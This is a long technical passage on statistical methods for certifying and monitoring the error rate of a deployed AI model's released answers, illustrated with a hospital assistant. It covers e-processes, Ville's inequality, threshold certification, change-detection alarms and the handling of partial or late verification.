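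A partial remedy is to compute a threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest. On the synthetic groups, this cut the exact bound's violations to between 0% and 7%. However, at a 10% target, the share of accepted cases fell from 62% to 2%, and the remedy offers no guarantee for a group harder than all the calibration groups.

### Runs with a growing calibration set

Hultberg and colleagues repeated runs in which the calibration set grew and the threshold changed with it. One simulation used a regression problem with a target of 5% and δ = 10%. After each new calibration case, they recalculated the threshold and its true error rate, which they could compute because they knew how the data were generated. A run failed if the true rate exceeded 5% at any calibration set size. This rule needs no slack because chance errors on individual test cases don't affect the true rate.

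In the simulation by Hultberg and colleagues, many runs exceeded the target at some point under a correction designed for one fixed size, but most stayed below it throughout under the path-wise correction. This agrees with their theorem, but they plot the runs as curves and do not count the failures, so a reader cannot calculate a confidence interval for the share of runs that failed or compare that share with the permitted 10%.

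In a test on ImageNet with a 10% target, a small increase in the number of calibration cases was enough to bring the prediction sets under the stricter correction back to the size they had with the fixed-size correction.

### What to report

Zhou and Wang recommend that papers on selective systems state the type of bound, the value of δ, and how the data were split. They also ask that papers report violation rates over repeated splits with binomial confidence intervals, include a random split as a control, and release the scores. The problems in these experiments suggest the following list for a system that runs continuously.

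1. The mean final error rate over all runs, and the mean over runs that released something.
2. The number of violating runs and the total number of runs, with a confidence interval.
3. The highest running error rate in each run, or at least its median and maximum, and the number of releases at which it occurred. A maximum over all runs tends to rise as experimenters add runs, so it is hard to compare between experiments on its own.
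4. The number of runs that refused, and the share of answers released in the others.
5. What changed from run to run: the order of the questions, the questions themselves, the calibration set, the model's updates, or the site.
6. The burn-in and the exact formula for any slack, with the same rule for every method. A second count against the bare target lets readers see how much the slack matters.

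A report on the hospital's assistant might read as follows, with invented figures. "We simulated 100 runs, each with a new calibration set and new questions from the hospital's log. The mean final error rate was 4.3%, or 4.5% excluding the five runs that released nothing. In 12 runs (95% interval 6% to 20%), the running error rate exceeded 5%, with no slack allowed, at some point after the first 500 releases. The highest running rate in any run was 7.1%, at release 540. All runs used the same sequence of weekly model updates, so the interval does not cover the effect of a bad update."

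## Certifying a release threshold for the whole run

Repeated experiments can estimate how often runs exceed the target, but an operator with a single run wants a limit on the probability of exceeding it before the run starts. One way to get this limit is to treat every candidate threshold as unsafe until verdicts from the run show otherwise. The evidence must stay valid however often the operator checks it, which rules out ordinary significance tests. An e-process meets this requirement and is easiest to understand as a gambler's wealth.

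### Betting that a threshold is safe

From here on, q stands for a release threshold and λ for the size of a bet. Suppose a sceptic holds that q is unsafe. This means that at every point in the run, given everything that has happened so far, an answer that q would release has at least a chance α of being wrong. The hospital bets against the sceptic with imaginary money. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, for each draft that q would release, multiplies its wealth by

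1 − λ(L_t − α),

where L_t is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A correct answer raises the wealth slightly, by a factor of 1 + λα, and an error lowers it by a factor of 1 − λ(1 − α). Drafts that q would withhold leave it unchanged. The hospital may choose a new λ for every draft, but only before it sees the verdict. It must also keep λ between 0 and 1/(1 − α), so that its wealth never becomes negative.

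If the sceptic is right, the game is at best fair. Let p_t be the chance, given the past, that the next answer q releases is wrong. The expected multiplier is

p_t·(1 − λ(1 − α)) + (1 − p_t)·(1 + λα) = 1 − λ(p_t − α),

which is at most 1 whenever p_t is at least α. The wealth may rise in a particular run, but it cannot grow in expectation. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, define an e-process slightly more broadly, as any non-negative process that never exceeds a non-negative supermartingale with an expected starting value of at most 1.

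Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how far luck can carry the gambler. The argument takes four steps.

1. Suppose q is unsafe and the hospital stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 1/δ. Stopping does not make the game favourable, so the expected wealth after T questions is still at most 1.
2. In runs that have reached 1/δ by then, the wealth is at least 1/δ. In all other runs it is at least 0.
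3. The expected wealth is therefore at least P/δ, where P is the chance of having reached 1/δ by question T. Since the expected wealth is at most 1, P is at most δ.
4. This holds for every T, so the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is also at most δ.

The hospital can therefore certify q the first time its wealth reaches 1/δ, and it can check after every verdict without weakening the guarantee. The argument does not require independent answers or a constant error rate.

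### Fifteen thresholds and a 5% target

Khosravi and Huo test fifteen candidate thresholds at once. If they tested each at δ = 10%, the chance of certifying at least one unsafe threshold could be far above 10%, so they divide the 10% equally among the thresholds. The evidence for a threshold must then reach 15/0.10 = 150.

Their method, CSA, caps the bet at 1/(2(1 − α)), which is 0.526 for a 5% target. At this bet, each correct answer raises the wealth by 2.6%, so reaching 150 takes 193 correct answers in a row. One error halves the wealth, and recovering the loss takes 27 correct answers in a row. A bet at the mathematical limit of 1.05 would reach 150 in 98 correct answers, but a single error would permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

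(The paper's pseudocode divides δ by 30 instead of 15. The evidence must then reach 300, which takes 220 error-free outputs at the capped bet.)

In practice CSA bets much less than the cap. Its bet is the average margin so far (α minus the error rate among the outputs that q would have released) divided by (1 − α)². For a threshold without errors, the bet is 0.055, so each correct answer adds less than 0.3% to the wealth and certification takes about 1,800 outputs. An error reduces the wealth by 5%, which takes about 20 correct answers to recover, and it also reduces later bets. If the first output is wrong, CSA places no bets until 20 correct answers have followed.

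### Conformal Selective Acting, step by step

CSA runs one e-process for each threshold.

1. Before deployment, the hospital uses calibration data to fit the confidence score and choose fifteen thresholds. Every e-process starts at 1, and no threshold has a certificate.
2. A question arrives, and the model drafts an answer and gets a score for it. CSA releases the draft if the score passes the loosest certified threshold. If there is no certified threshold, it abstains.
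3. The verifier checks the draft, whether or not CSA released it.
4. CSA updates the e-process of every threshold that would have released the draft.
5. Any threshold whose e-process reaches 150 receives a certificate, which it keeps for the rest of the run.
6. The loosest certified threshold applies to the next question. The hospital may now also update the model and the score.

CSA withholds every draft at first, so it needs verdicts on withheld drafts. If the verifier checked only released answers, the assistant would never release one. So a hospital would have to run the assistant for some time without showing its answers to clinicians.

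The fifteen updates take about 7 microseconds, while the model takes some 17 seconds to write an answer. Verdicts can require far more resources. When they do, CSA can send a random share π of drafts to the verifier and give each verdict a weight of 1/π. It must then make smaller bets, because each verdict counts for more. In Khosravi and Huo's test of partial checking from the previous section, the first certificate arrived after 70 questions on average with full checking and after 705 when the verifier checked a tenth of the drafts. Both needed about 70 verdicts on average, so partial checking reduced the number of verdicts only after certification.

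### What the theorem guarantees

With N_T released answers after question T, and N = max(N_T, 1), the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, simultaneously for all T ≥ 1,

R_T ≤ α + ν_T + c₁·√(ℓ_T / N) + c₂·ℓ_T / N,

where ℓ_T = log(1/δ) + log log(e·N_T + e). The constants c₁ and c₂ are the same for every deployment. The term ν_T is an allowance for drift, averaged over the released answers, and is zero if certified thresholds never deteriorate. The running error rate among released answers then stays below the target plus slack of order 1/√N, up to the slowly growing logarithm.

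The proof uses δ twice, once to bound the chance that CSA ever deploys an unsafe threshold and once to bound the chance that a safe threshold still produces too many errors. For the second bound, Khosravi and Huo build another supermartingale from the errors among released answers and apply Ville's inequality to successive stretches of the run, each twice as long as the last.

At δ = 10%, the slack after 10,000 releases is about 2 percentage points, as calculated earlier. A hospital that needs a realised rate of at most 5% at that point would have to run CSA with a target of about 3%, which makes certification harder. Part of this slack is avoidable, because the proof treats every verdict as if it varied as much as a coin toss, although errors at a rate of 5% vary much less. A bound that used the actual variance could more than halve the main term. Dubey and Huo (2026) suggest the same refinement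 for a similar bound in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*.

### What the assumptions protect

The hospital must fix the model, the score and the bet before it sees a verdict. If it instead retrained the score on each verdict and rescored the same draft before updating the e-processes, flagged drafts would get bad scores and count as withheld. The evidence would then consist almost entirely of correct answers, and a threshold that lets through 20% errors could be certified in a few hundred outputs.

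The same problem can arise before deployment. Khosravi and Huo give the e-processes a head start by running them on calibration questions, which is valid only if those questions were not used to fit the score.

The theorem also assumes that loosening the threshold never lowers the error rate among released answers. Khosravi and Huo rely on isotonic calibration for this, which fits a monotone curve to held-out data, but the error rates in deployment may still not be monotone. CSA seems to depend on this assumption less than the theorem suggests, because it certifies each threshold separately. If error rates do not change over time, dividing δ among the thresholds limits the chance of certifying an unsafe one, even if the error rates are not monotone. Monotonicity matters more for methods that avoid dividing δ, such as that of Xu and colleagues, described below.

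The assumption most likely to fail at the hospital is that a safe threshold stays safe. An e-process that reaches 150 is evidence against the claim that the threshold has been unsafe all along, but it does not show that the threshold is safe now. In *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, Yu (2026) states this limit for a related method, which decides when a fast model can replace a slower reasoning model. The method controls the current risk at every step if the data are independent draws from one population, but for an arbitrary stream of data it controls only an average of past risks, weighted toward steps with larger bets.

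In the basic version of CSA, certificates are permanent. If an update raises a certified threshold's error rate from 3% to 8%, CSA keeps releasing answers at that threshold. The theorem covers this only if the operator has declared a large enough drift allowance, and then the permitted error rate rises by the same amount.

Khosravi and Huo checked stability on their live mathematics model, which they updated after every hundred problems. The estimated loosest safe threshold became stricter after three of seven updates. The estimated deterioration totaled about 0.40, which they took as consistent with drift that stays bounded over time. But adding a drift allowance of 0.40 to their 40% target would permit an error rate of 80%, so the theorem would guarantee almost nothing. They set the allowance to zero in the live experiments.

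The drops may have been due to chance, however. The model's accuracy in the eight batches ranged from 40% to 56%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points in batches of a hundred. An operator therefore can't confirm or rule out stability from data of this size.

A second version of CSA revokes all certificates at times fixed in advance and starts again, with a smaller share of δ for each new period. Khosravi and Huo put recertification at roughly 100 to 400 questions per restart. The hospital would need more. If it restarted after every weekly update and received 700 questions a week, about as many as the European hospital assistant in the first section, the evidence would have to reach 247 in the first week. A threshold with a 3% error rate needs about 1,130 outputs to reach that level, even with the best constant bet,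 so the week would usually end before the assistant had released anything. By the 52nd week, certification would require 517 error-free outputs even at the largest bet CSA allows.

Bad scores and noisy verdicts do less damage to the guarantee, though they can make it useless. In simulations with a 30% target, Khosravi and Huo shifted all confidence scores by up to 0.15 in either direction. The mean error rate stayed below 20%, but the share of answers released varied from 34% to 68%. Reversing a random 20% of verdicts cut the share released from 60% to 35%. With a 5% target, a verifier that wrongly flagged 5% of correct answers would leave even a perfect assistant no margin, and CSA could not reliably certify anything.

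### How long certification takes

Khosravi and Huo bound the expected number of questions before a safe threshold earns its certificate:

4·(log(1/δ_q) + 1) / η².

Here δ_q is the threshold's share of δ, so 1/δ_q is 150. The margin η is the share of questions on which the threshold releases an answer, multiplied by the target error rate minus the error rate of the released answers. A margin of 2 points could mean that the threshold releases every answer and 3% are wrong, or that it releases 40% of answers and none are wrong.

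For a margin of 2 points, the bound is about 60,000 questions, or about 20 months at a hundred questions a day. For 5 points, it is about 9,600 questions, or about three months, but with a 5% target that margin requires a system that releases every answer and never makes an error. If the threshold with the 3% error rate releases only half of the answers, its margin falls to 1 point and the bound rises to 240,000 questions.

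The bound assumes a small fixed bet of η/2, and better bets need far fewer outputs. For a threshold with error rate p, the constant bet that makes wealth grow fastest is (α − p)/(α(1 − α)). The table's estimates of how many outputs each bet needs are the logarithm of 150 divided by the average growth per output. They assume independent errors and ignore the learning period of CSA's own bet.

| True error rate of the threshold | Best constant bet, up to 0.526 | Always 0.526 | CSA's own bet |
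|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 193 | 193 | 1,800 |
| 3% | 1,030 | 1,140 | 11,500 |
| 4% | 4,450 | usually never | 46,000 |

A large bet is risky when the error rate is near the target. At a 4% error rate, the threshold is safe, but a constant bet of 0.526 loses money on average because it loses more on errors than it gains on correct answers. CSA's bet avoids this loss, but at a 3% or 4% error rate it needs more than ten times as many outputs as the best constant bet.

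Khosravi and Huo prove that no method can improve on the way certification time depends on δ and η. Their upper and lower bounds have the same form, but the constants are far apart. With a 5% target and a threshold that releases everything and has a 3% error rate, the lower bound is about 1,000 questions and the upper bound is 60,000. A different method might therefore speed up certification in this case, contrary to their conclusion that only a better confidence score could.

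The delay comes from dividing by (1 − α)², which is much larger than the variance of the errors when the target is low. At a 30% target, CSA's formula gives a bet a little under half the ideal size, and at 5% it gives one-nineteenth of the ideal size. Khosravi and Huo used a 30% target when they tested the formula against fixed bets, which may explain why it did well. Certification took 337 rounds on average, compared with 317 for the best fixed bet.

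Yu's rule sets each bet by dividing the sum of past margins by one plus the sum of their squares, so it adjusts to the variance. With CSA's cap, it would certify the threshold whose error rate is 3% after about 1,150 outputs. The hospital could adopt this rule without weakening the guarantee, since any bet within the limits is valid if it depends only on the past.

On GSM8K with a 5% target, CSA released 72% of answers with an error rate of 2.6%. At CSA's own slow bet, certifying a threshold with that error rate takes about 8,000 outputs, but the benchmark has only 1,055 evaluation questions. CSA could probably certify the threshold only because each run went through the same questions thirty times, whereas a hospital would need thousands of new questions.

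### Certifying the true risk instead

Xu and colleagues use almost the same bet, but they certify the threshold's true risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold their method selects has a true risk at or below the target at every step. This guarantee needs no slack, but it requires the stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from one population.

The loss is an error per question, so a stricter threshold never has a higher risk. The method can therefore avoid dividing δ among the candidates by selecting a threshold only if all stricter ones have passed. To select an unsafe threshold, it would first have to pass the one at the boundary, where the risk equals the target. Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to δ, however many candidates there are. With δ = 10%, the evidence has to reach only 10 instead of 150, which takes 89 error-free cases at a bet of 0.526.

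CSA could copy this rule if error rates were stable and monotone, but it might not gain much. When errors are counted per released answer, the only evidence about a strict threshold comes from the few drafts it would release, and looser thresholds could not be certified until there was enough of that evidence. In the setting of Xu and colleagues, every question counts as evidence about every threshold, and a withheld answer counts as a success.

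Their method can also choose which cases to label. It sets the probability of requesting a label after seeing the input, then weights the result to correct for this selection. A hospital could use most of its expert reviews on cases likely to show whether a looser threshold is safe. By contrast, CSA's partial checking lets the probability change over time but not with the content of the question.

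Hultberg and colleagues also certify the true risk for independent draws, but without bets. They select the least strict threshold whose error rate on the calibration cases so far is at or below α − γ_n. For a 5% target and losses of 0 or 1, the margin is

γ_n = 1.44·√(α(1 − α)·h_n / n),

where h_n grows roughly like 2·log log n. With δ = 10%, this gives the limit of 26 errors in 1,000 cases from the second section, and it accepts error rates of up to 4.2% at 10,000 cases and 4.7% at 100,000. They prove that no margin can shrink at a faster rate without the true risk eventually exceeding the target.

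Betting can do better at a particular sample size. With a constant bet of 0.42, the rule of Xu and colleagues accepts up to 34 errors in 1,000 cases, while the rule of Hultberg and colleagues accepts up to 26. At 10,000 cases, the betting rule accepts fewer errors, 387 compared with 417, because the bet is too large for thresholds close to the target. A bet that adapts to the data could avoid much of this loss, but Hultberg and colleagues point out that Xu and colleagues' analysis does not show how fast the risk approaches the target. Hultberg and colleagues' formula does, and an operator can calculate it before collecting any data.

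CSA differs less from the other two methods than the two kinds of guarantee suggest. The first half of its proof also shows that, with probability 1 − δ, every deployed threshold has a true risk within the target at the time it is used. The second half turns this into a limit on realised errors, and an operator could add the same step to either of the other methods. CSA's own contributions are that it counts errors per released answer and can work with a changing model, provided that certified thresholds stay safe.

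### Why an average guarantee cannot back a bet

The hospital may already have a threshold from conformal prediction or conformal risk control, with an expected error rate within the target. Dubey and Huo explain why testing that threshold with an e-process during deployment fails. They study a question-answering service in which several sites hold the documents and cannot pool them. Each site scores a shared list of possible answers, and a central hub returns the set of answers that pass a threshold. A miss is a returned set that doesn't contain the true answer.

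Their bet runs in the opposite direction from CSA's. It multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(M_t − b), where M_t is 1 for a miss and b is the miss rate the operator allows, so high wealth is evidence of too many misses. Ville's inequality applies only if, at every step, the chance of a miss given the past, including the calibration set, is at most b.

Suppose half of all calibration sets lead to a miss rate of 5% and the other half to 15%. The average is 10%, so a guarantee of 10% on average is correct. Now set b to 10% and λ to 1. Over the first question the expected wealth stays at 1, because the expected multiplier is 0.95 for the good calibration sets and 1.05 for the bad ones. But all questions in a run share one calibration set, so the multipliers compound. After 100 questions the expected wealth is

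(0.95^100 + 1.05^100) / 2 ≈ 66.

Ville's inequality no longer applies. In runs with a bad calibration set, the wealth keeps growing and eventually passes any level the operator has chosen. At least half of all runs end in an alarm, even though the average guarantee held throughout.

Dubey and Huo's example uses 100 calibration cases and a 10% target. The expected miss rate is 9.9%, but by the Beta law from the third section, about 45% of calibration sets give a rate above 10%. They therefore set b to 17.5%, which the true miss rate exceeds for only 1.25% of calibration sets. This makes the test less sensitive, since a true miss rate of 15% now counts as acceptable. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target for errors per question, the same formula would give the hospital a limit of about 6.7%.

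CSA tests each threshold on new verdicts, so its guarantee does not depend on the calibration set and it does not need such a limit. An unlucky calibration set can delay certification or reduce the number of releases, but it does not make the bet favourable for an unsafe threshold.

If the operator replaces the system during the run, a proof cannot simply exclude the runs with a wrong certificate and apply Ville's inequality to the rest, even when each certificate is correct with high probability. Dubey and Huo construct a counterexample. Suppose the first answer has a 5% chance of being a miss, and the operator switches to a new system only if it is not a miss. The new system's certificate has, say, a 20% chance of being wrong. Excluding the runs with a wrong certificate removes only runs whose first answer was not a miss, so the first answer is a miss in 6.2% of the remaining runs. Ville's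 inequality therefore cannot be applied to the remaining runs, because a bet on a miss that was fair over all runs is favourable among them.

The proof keeps all runs and sets the wealth to zero as soon as a wrong certificate comes into use. The modified wealth cannot grow in expectation, so Ville's inequality applies. The chance of a false alarm is then at most the allowance for the bet plus the total allowance for wrong certificates, however often the operator replaces the system.

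## Monitoring a live deployment and responding to alarms

A certified threshold can later become unsafe, for example after a model update. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) notes the same problem in robotics, where its certificate shows only that a robot's safety margin was adequate at some time in the past. The hospital therefore also needs a monitor that raises an alarm when the assistant gets worse. It can build one from the same kind of bet, with the direction reversed.

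### Certification and alarms

Certification starts from the hypothesis that a threshold is unsafe and bets on correct answers. An alarm starts from the hypothesis that the threshold is safe and bets on errors. For each released answer, it multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(L_t − α),

so an error raises the wealth and a correct answer lowers it. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δ, and Ville's inequality applies as before. In certification, δ limits the chance of approving an unsafe threshold. In an alarm, it limits the chance of stopping a safe one. Neither test limits the opposite mistake.

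The absence of an alarm therefore does not prove that the deployment is safe. Suppose the hospital runs both tests on one threshold, with a 5% target and δ = 10%, so that each test must reach a wealth of 10. After 1,000 answers, certification requires 35 errors or fewer and the alarm requires 66 or more, even with the best constant bet chosen in hindsight. With 36 to 65 errors, neither test reaches a conclusion. An assistant with a true error rate of 6% falls in that range about three quarters of the time.

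The alarm's speed depends mostly on the system's true error rate. With the best constant bet and independent errors, it takes about 2,300 answers to detect a rate of 6%, 285 for 8%, 110 for 10% and 17 for 20%. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, likewise find that their method's expected delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

### The monitor of Timans and colleagues

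*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) turns this bet into a general monitor. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss at every step, given everything that has happened so far, is at most the target, and the alternative is that it exceeds the target at some step. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, but the method assumes nothing about how the data change, and cases may depend on one another.

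The bet λ must be at least 0 and below 1/α, and it may use only past losses. Timans and colleagues set it to

(m − α) / (v + (m − α)²),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the losses so far. They cap it at 1/(2α), which is 10 for the hospital, and set it to zero when m is below the target.

They run one such process for each candidate threshold and keep a list of the thresholds whose alarms have not gone off. A threshold that stays safe remains on this list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. Unsafe thresholds can be on the list too. Before the first verdict, it contains every candidate, including one that releases everything. An operator who always used the loosest threshold on the list would be treating the absence of an alarm as proof that the threshold is safe. Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers each threshold over time, but not a rule that keeps choosing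 among them.

They prove less about detection. If the risk rises clearly above the target and stays there, the alarm eventually goes off with probability one. The result does not limit how long this takes, and it does not cover violations that end. For example, the alarm may miss an update that makes 20% of answers wrong if someone reverses it after a dozen answers.

An alarm also gives little information about the current risk. Once the risk has exceeded the target at any step, the hypothesis remains false, so an alarm raised long after the system has recovered does not count as a false alarm.

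### Why a good record delays the alarm

Suppose the hospital uses a constant bet of 0.63, which is ideal for detecting an error rate of 8%. If the assistant starts at 8%, the alarm takes about 285 answers. If it first releases 1,000 answers with a 3% error rate, the wealth falls to about 0.00000004. When the rate then jumps to 8%, the wealth has to recover from that low before the alarm can sound, which takes about 2,400 answers. If the good period lasts 10,000 answers instead, the alarm takes about 21,000 answers after the jump. Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that also grows in proportion to the length of the good period.

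Their own bet avoids most of the losses because it is zero while the average error rate is below the target, but this also means the monitor cannot react until the average rises above 5%. If the error rate jumps to 8% after 10,000 answers at 3%, the average takes about 6,700 more answers to reach 5% (see the second section). The alarm then takes roughly another 2,000 answers because the bets are tiny at first.

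A sliding window, which uses only the most recent cases, shortens the delay. Timans and colleagues tested windows in three settings, each with a 10% target, δ = 10% and 50 trials. In the first, a detector had to spot foreign images whose share of the stream rose every 200 steps. In the second, a classifier labelled satellite photographs of land use that changed over the years. The third concerned the gradual decay of a ship's gas turbine. They compared their monitor with a simple rule that raises an alarm when the average loss exceeds the target. The table gives mean delays in steps, averaged over many thresholds.

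| Setting | Window | Simple average: delay | Simple average: thresholds with false alarms in over 10% of trials | Betting monitor: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign images | none | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| Foreign images | 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 |
| Foreign images | 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite photographs | none | 166 | 2% | 262 |
| Satellite photographs | 365 | 137 | 3% | 239 |
| Gas turbine | none | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 |
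| Gas turbine | 200 | 293 | 0% | 419 |
| Gas turbine | 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in any of these settings. For a single threshold, zero false alarms in 50 trials gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the false alarm rate. The betting monitor was slower than the simple average, but a short window made the simple average nearly useless on the foreign images. When foreign images took over the stream almost at once, the betting monitor took 91 steps to detect the change. Most of that delay was probably burn-in, since the monitor raised no alarms during the first 100 steps.

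Using a window only to set the size of the bets does not weaken the guarantee, since a bet may depend on the past in any way. If the window also removes old gains and losses from the wealth, every new window adds another chance of a false alarm, and δ no longer bounds the probability of a false alarm over the whole run.

### Restarts and repeated false alarms

Change detection deals with the good record by starting new bets all the time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalise two classical methods. Write m_t for the multiplier 1 + λ(L_t − α) and W_t for the monitor's wealth. The Shiryaev–Roberts method stakes a new unit of money at every answer and adds up the results:

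W_t = m_t·(W_{t−1} + 1).

CUSUM keeps only the most successful of these bets:

W_t = m_t·max(W_{t−1}, 1).

Under either rule, a long good period cannot push the starting point for the next bet below 1, but the guarantee is weaker. The Shiryaev–Roberts gambler puts in one unit per answer, so if the system is safe, the gambler's expected total when the alarm goes off is at most the expected number of answers until then. That total is at least the alarm level A, so a false alarm takes at least A answers on average. CUSUM never holds more money than Shiryaev–Roberts, so it has the same guarantee. Shin and colleagues call any process with this property an e-detector. At the same alarm level, Shiryaev–Roberts never detects a change later than CUSUM.

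A level of 10 would now guarantee an average of only ten answers between false alarms. The level has to be 10,000 to guarantee an average of 10,000 answers, or 100 days at a hundred answers a day. If the system runs indefinitely, false alarms will usually keep coming. Saha and Ramdas (2026) also show in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that the chance of a false alarm within m answers is at most m/A, where A is the level. To keep that chance to at most 10% over a year of 36,500 answers, the hospital needs a level of 365,000. At that level, detecting a rate of 8% takes about 1,590 answers.

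An operator can also limit the false-alarm probability over an endless run by shrinking the stakes so that they sum to at most 1. Later bets then start with less money, and Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. The next table compares the methods, using the constant bet from above and the stakes that Saha and Ramdas suggest. The error rate is 3% in the good period and then jumps to 8%.

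| Method | If the system is safe | Delay, no good period | Delay after 1,000 good answers | Delay after 10,000 good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, level 10 | at most a 10% chance of ever raising an alarm | 285 | 2,390 | 21,400 |
| CUSUM, level 10,000 | at least 10,000 answers to a false alarm on average | 1,140 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Shrinking stakes, level 10 | at most a 10% chance of ever raising an alarm | 350 | 1,720 | 2,070 |

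For a hospital that expects long good periods, shrinking stakes look better than a single bet in almost every respect. CUSUM raises an alarm even faster after a good period, if the hospital can accept an occasional false alarm. But even with CUSUM, about 91 wrong answers get through before the alarm, compared with 57 at a 5% error rate.

### Missing and late verdicts

These delays assume a verdict on every released answer. If an expert has to check the answers, the hospital may only afford to check a random tenth of them. The alarm still needs about 285 verdicts to detect a rate that has been 8% from the start, but collecting them now takes about 2,850 answers. At a hundred answers a day, the delay grows from about three days to about a month.

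If every answer has the same chance π of being checked, the monitor can simply bet on the checked ones. But the hospital may prefer to check doubtful answers more often. Suppose it checks every low-confidence answer and one in twenty of the others. Low-confidence answers make up 20% of the total and are wrong 12% of the time, while the others are wrong 2.5% of the time. The true error rate is 4.4%, but 10.4% of the checked answers are wrong, so a monitor that treated them as a random sample of all answers would soon raise a false alarm.

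The remedy is the 1/π weighting from the previous section, with π set to each answer's own chance of being checked. An error found among the rarely checked answers then counts twenty times, and unchecked answers count as zero. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes this as the standard correction when inspectors choose cases selectively but with known, recorded probabilities. In Xu and colleagues' proof, an error contributes 1/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is 1, as if the hospital had checked everything.

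In certification, weighting also forces smaller bets. When a tenth of answers are checked, the largest permitted bet falls from 1.05 to 0.10. In an alarm, weighting doesn't change the range of permitted bets, because an error raises the wealth.

A second language model can supply some of the missing labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many machine-made labels with a few true ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is the error rate the model reports on the unchecked answers, plus a correction from the checked ones. If the model flags 7% of unchecked answers, and on the checked answers it flags 8% where the experts find 6%, the estimate is 5%. The correction removes the model's bias however poor the model is, so the false-alarm guarantee does not depend on its quality. A better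 model does allow faster detection, but every round still needs at least some true labels. Their monitor tracks the average risk since launch, so a long good record delays its alarm too.

Late verdicts also delay the detection of a change. If checking takes a week, 700 answers go out before the first verdict on a changed system arrives. At an error rate of 8%, 56 of them are wrong. Verdicts can also arrive out of order. Those on answers that someone reports may come back within a day, while the rest take a week. The first answers checked are then nearly all wrong, and a monitor that uses verdicts as they arrive will raise a false alarm. The hospital should feed verdicts to the monitor in the order in which it released the answers, even if some verdicts have to wait.

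### A monitor that kept firing

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested what happens when a monitor of this family automatically controls a learning system. They used three pretrained forecasting models on five data streams: two from electricity transformers and one each on weather, electricity use and traffic. An adapter, mostly a Kalman filter (a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive), corrected the forecasts after every step. The monitor compared the adapter's latest error score with its previous 250 scores and bet that unusually high scores would continue.

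It tested whether the scores were exchangeable. If they were, each run had at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm, so the expected number of runs with an alarm was at most about 7 of 135. All 135 runs raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 times each. Han and Qu had added no errors to these streams, but they do not claim that nothing changed in them. Real weather changes, so many of the alarms may have been correct in the narrow sense that the scores were not exchangeable. The 135 runs also come from only five streams, so they are far from independent.

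Han and Qu narrowed down the cause with two control experiments. When they fed the monitor artificial exchangeable scores, at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm in any condition, so neither the code nor the mathematics was at fault. They then generated drift-free data, consisting of a smooth pattern plus independent noise, and ran it through the complete adaptive pipeline. At most 3 of 60 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 60 did, within the first 67 steps. The adapter producing the scores was changing, and this was enough to violate the hypothesis of exchangeability. Han and Qu could not tell which part of the loop was responsible.

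Replacing the monitor did not help. On the recorded data, both e-detectors still raised alarms in every run at alarm levels of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a median of 320 alarms per run, when between one and five were expected.

The alarms did damage because of the automatic response they triggered. Each alarm raised the filter's assumed noise tenfold, which gave new data more weight, and this increase faded over 50 steps. It also partly reset the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty and changed how fast the filter discounted old data. On the weather stream, forecast errors rose for a while shortly before step 18,536. The monitor raised an alarm every five to ten steps during that period, so the assumed noise stayed at least eight times its normal level. At step 18,536, the squared error of one forecasting model reached about 115,500, compared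 with 9,800 for the same filter without the monitor. With the other two models, the filter broke down completely in all six runs.

Han and Qu then tested the parts of the response separately. The partial reset alone reproduced all six breakdowns, while the noise boost alone caused none in nine runs. When feedback arrived 96 steps late, the full response no longer caused breakdowns, but final errors were still higher than without it. The response was intended to help the filter adapt to drift, but on artificial data with real drift, the monitored filter adapted more slowly than the plain one in all three trials, and its final error was about four times as high.

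One component, a rule that limits the influence of any single extreme error, did help on most streams. On one transformer stream, isolated false readings raised the error of the plain filter by 332% and that of the filter with this rule by 15%. The benefit did not depend on any guarantee about false alarms.

The hospital's situation is only partly comparable, because the hypothesis of Timans and colleagues allows dependence and drift as long as the risk stays within the target at every step. If the assistant's error rate is 3% in three weeks out of four and 7% in the other, it averages 4% and the contract may be in little danger. The hypothesis is still false, however, and a monitor that restarts its bets could keep raising alarms.

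### Choosing what to monitor and how to respond

If the verifier checks every released answer, the hospital can compute its running error rate exactly and doesn't need a test to know whether it complies with the contract. A test is useful for assessing the current risk, which determines where the running rate is heading. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should react to harmful changes and ignore benign ones. Neither a test of exchangeability nor the detectors of Saha and Ramdas do this. The detectors look for a change in any direction, so they would also react if the error rate improved from 4% to 2%.

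The hospital can also allow for ordinary variation by testing whether the error rate exceeds 6% instead of 5%. If the error rate is 8% from the start, detection with a single bet and an alarm level of 10 then takes about 710 answers instead of 285.

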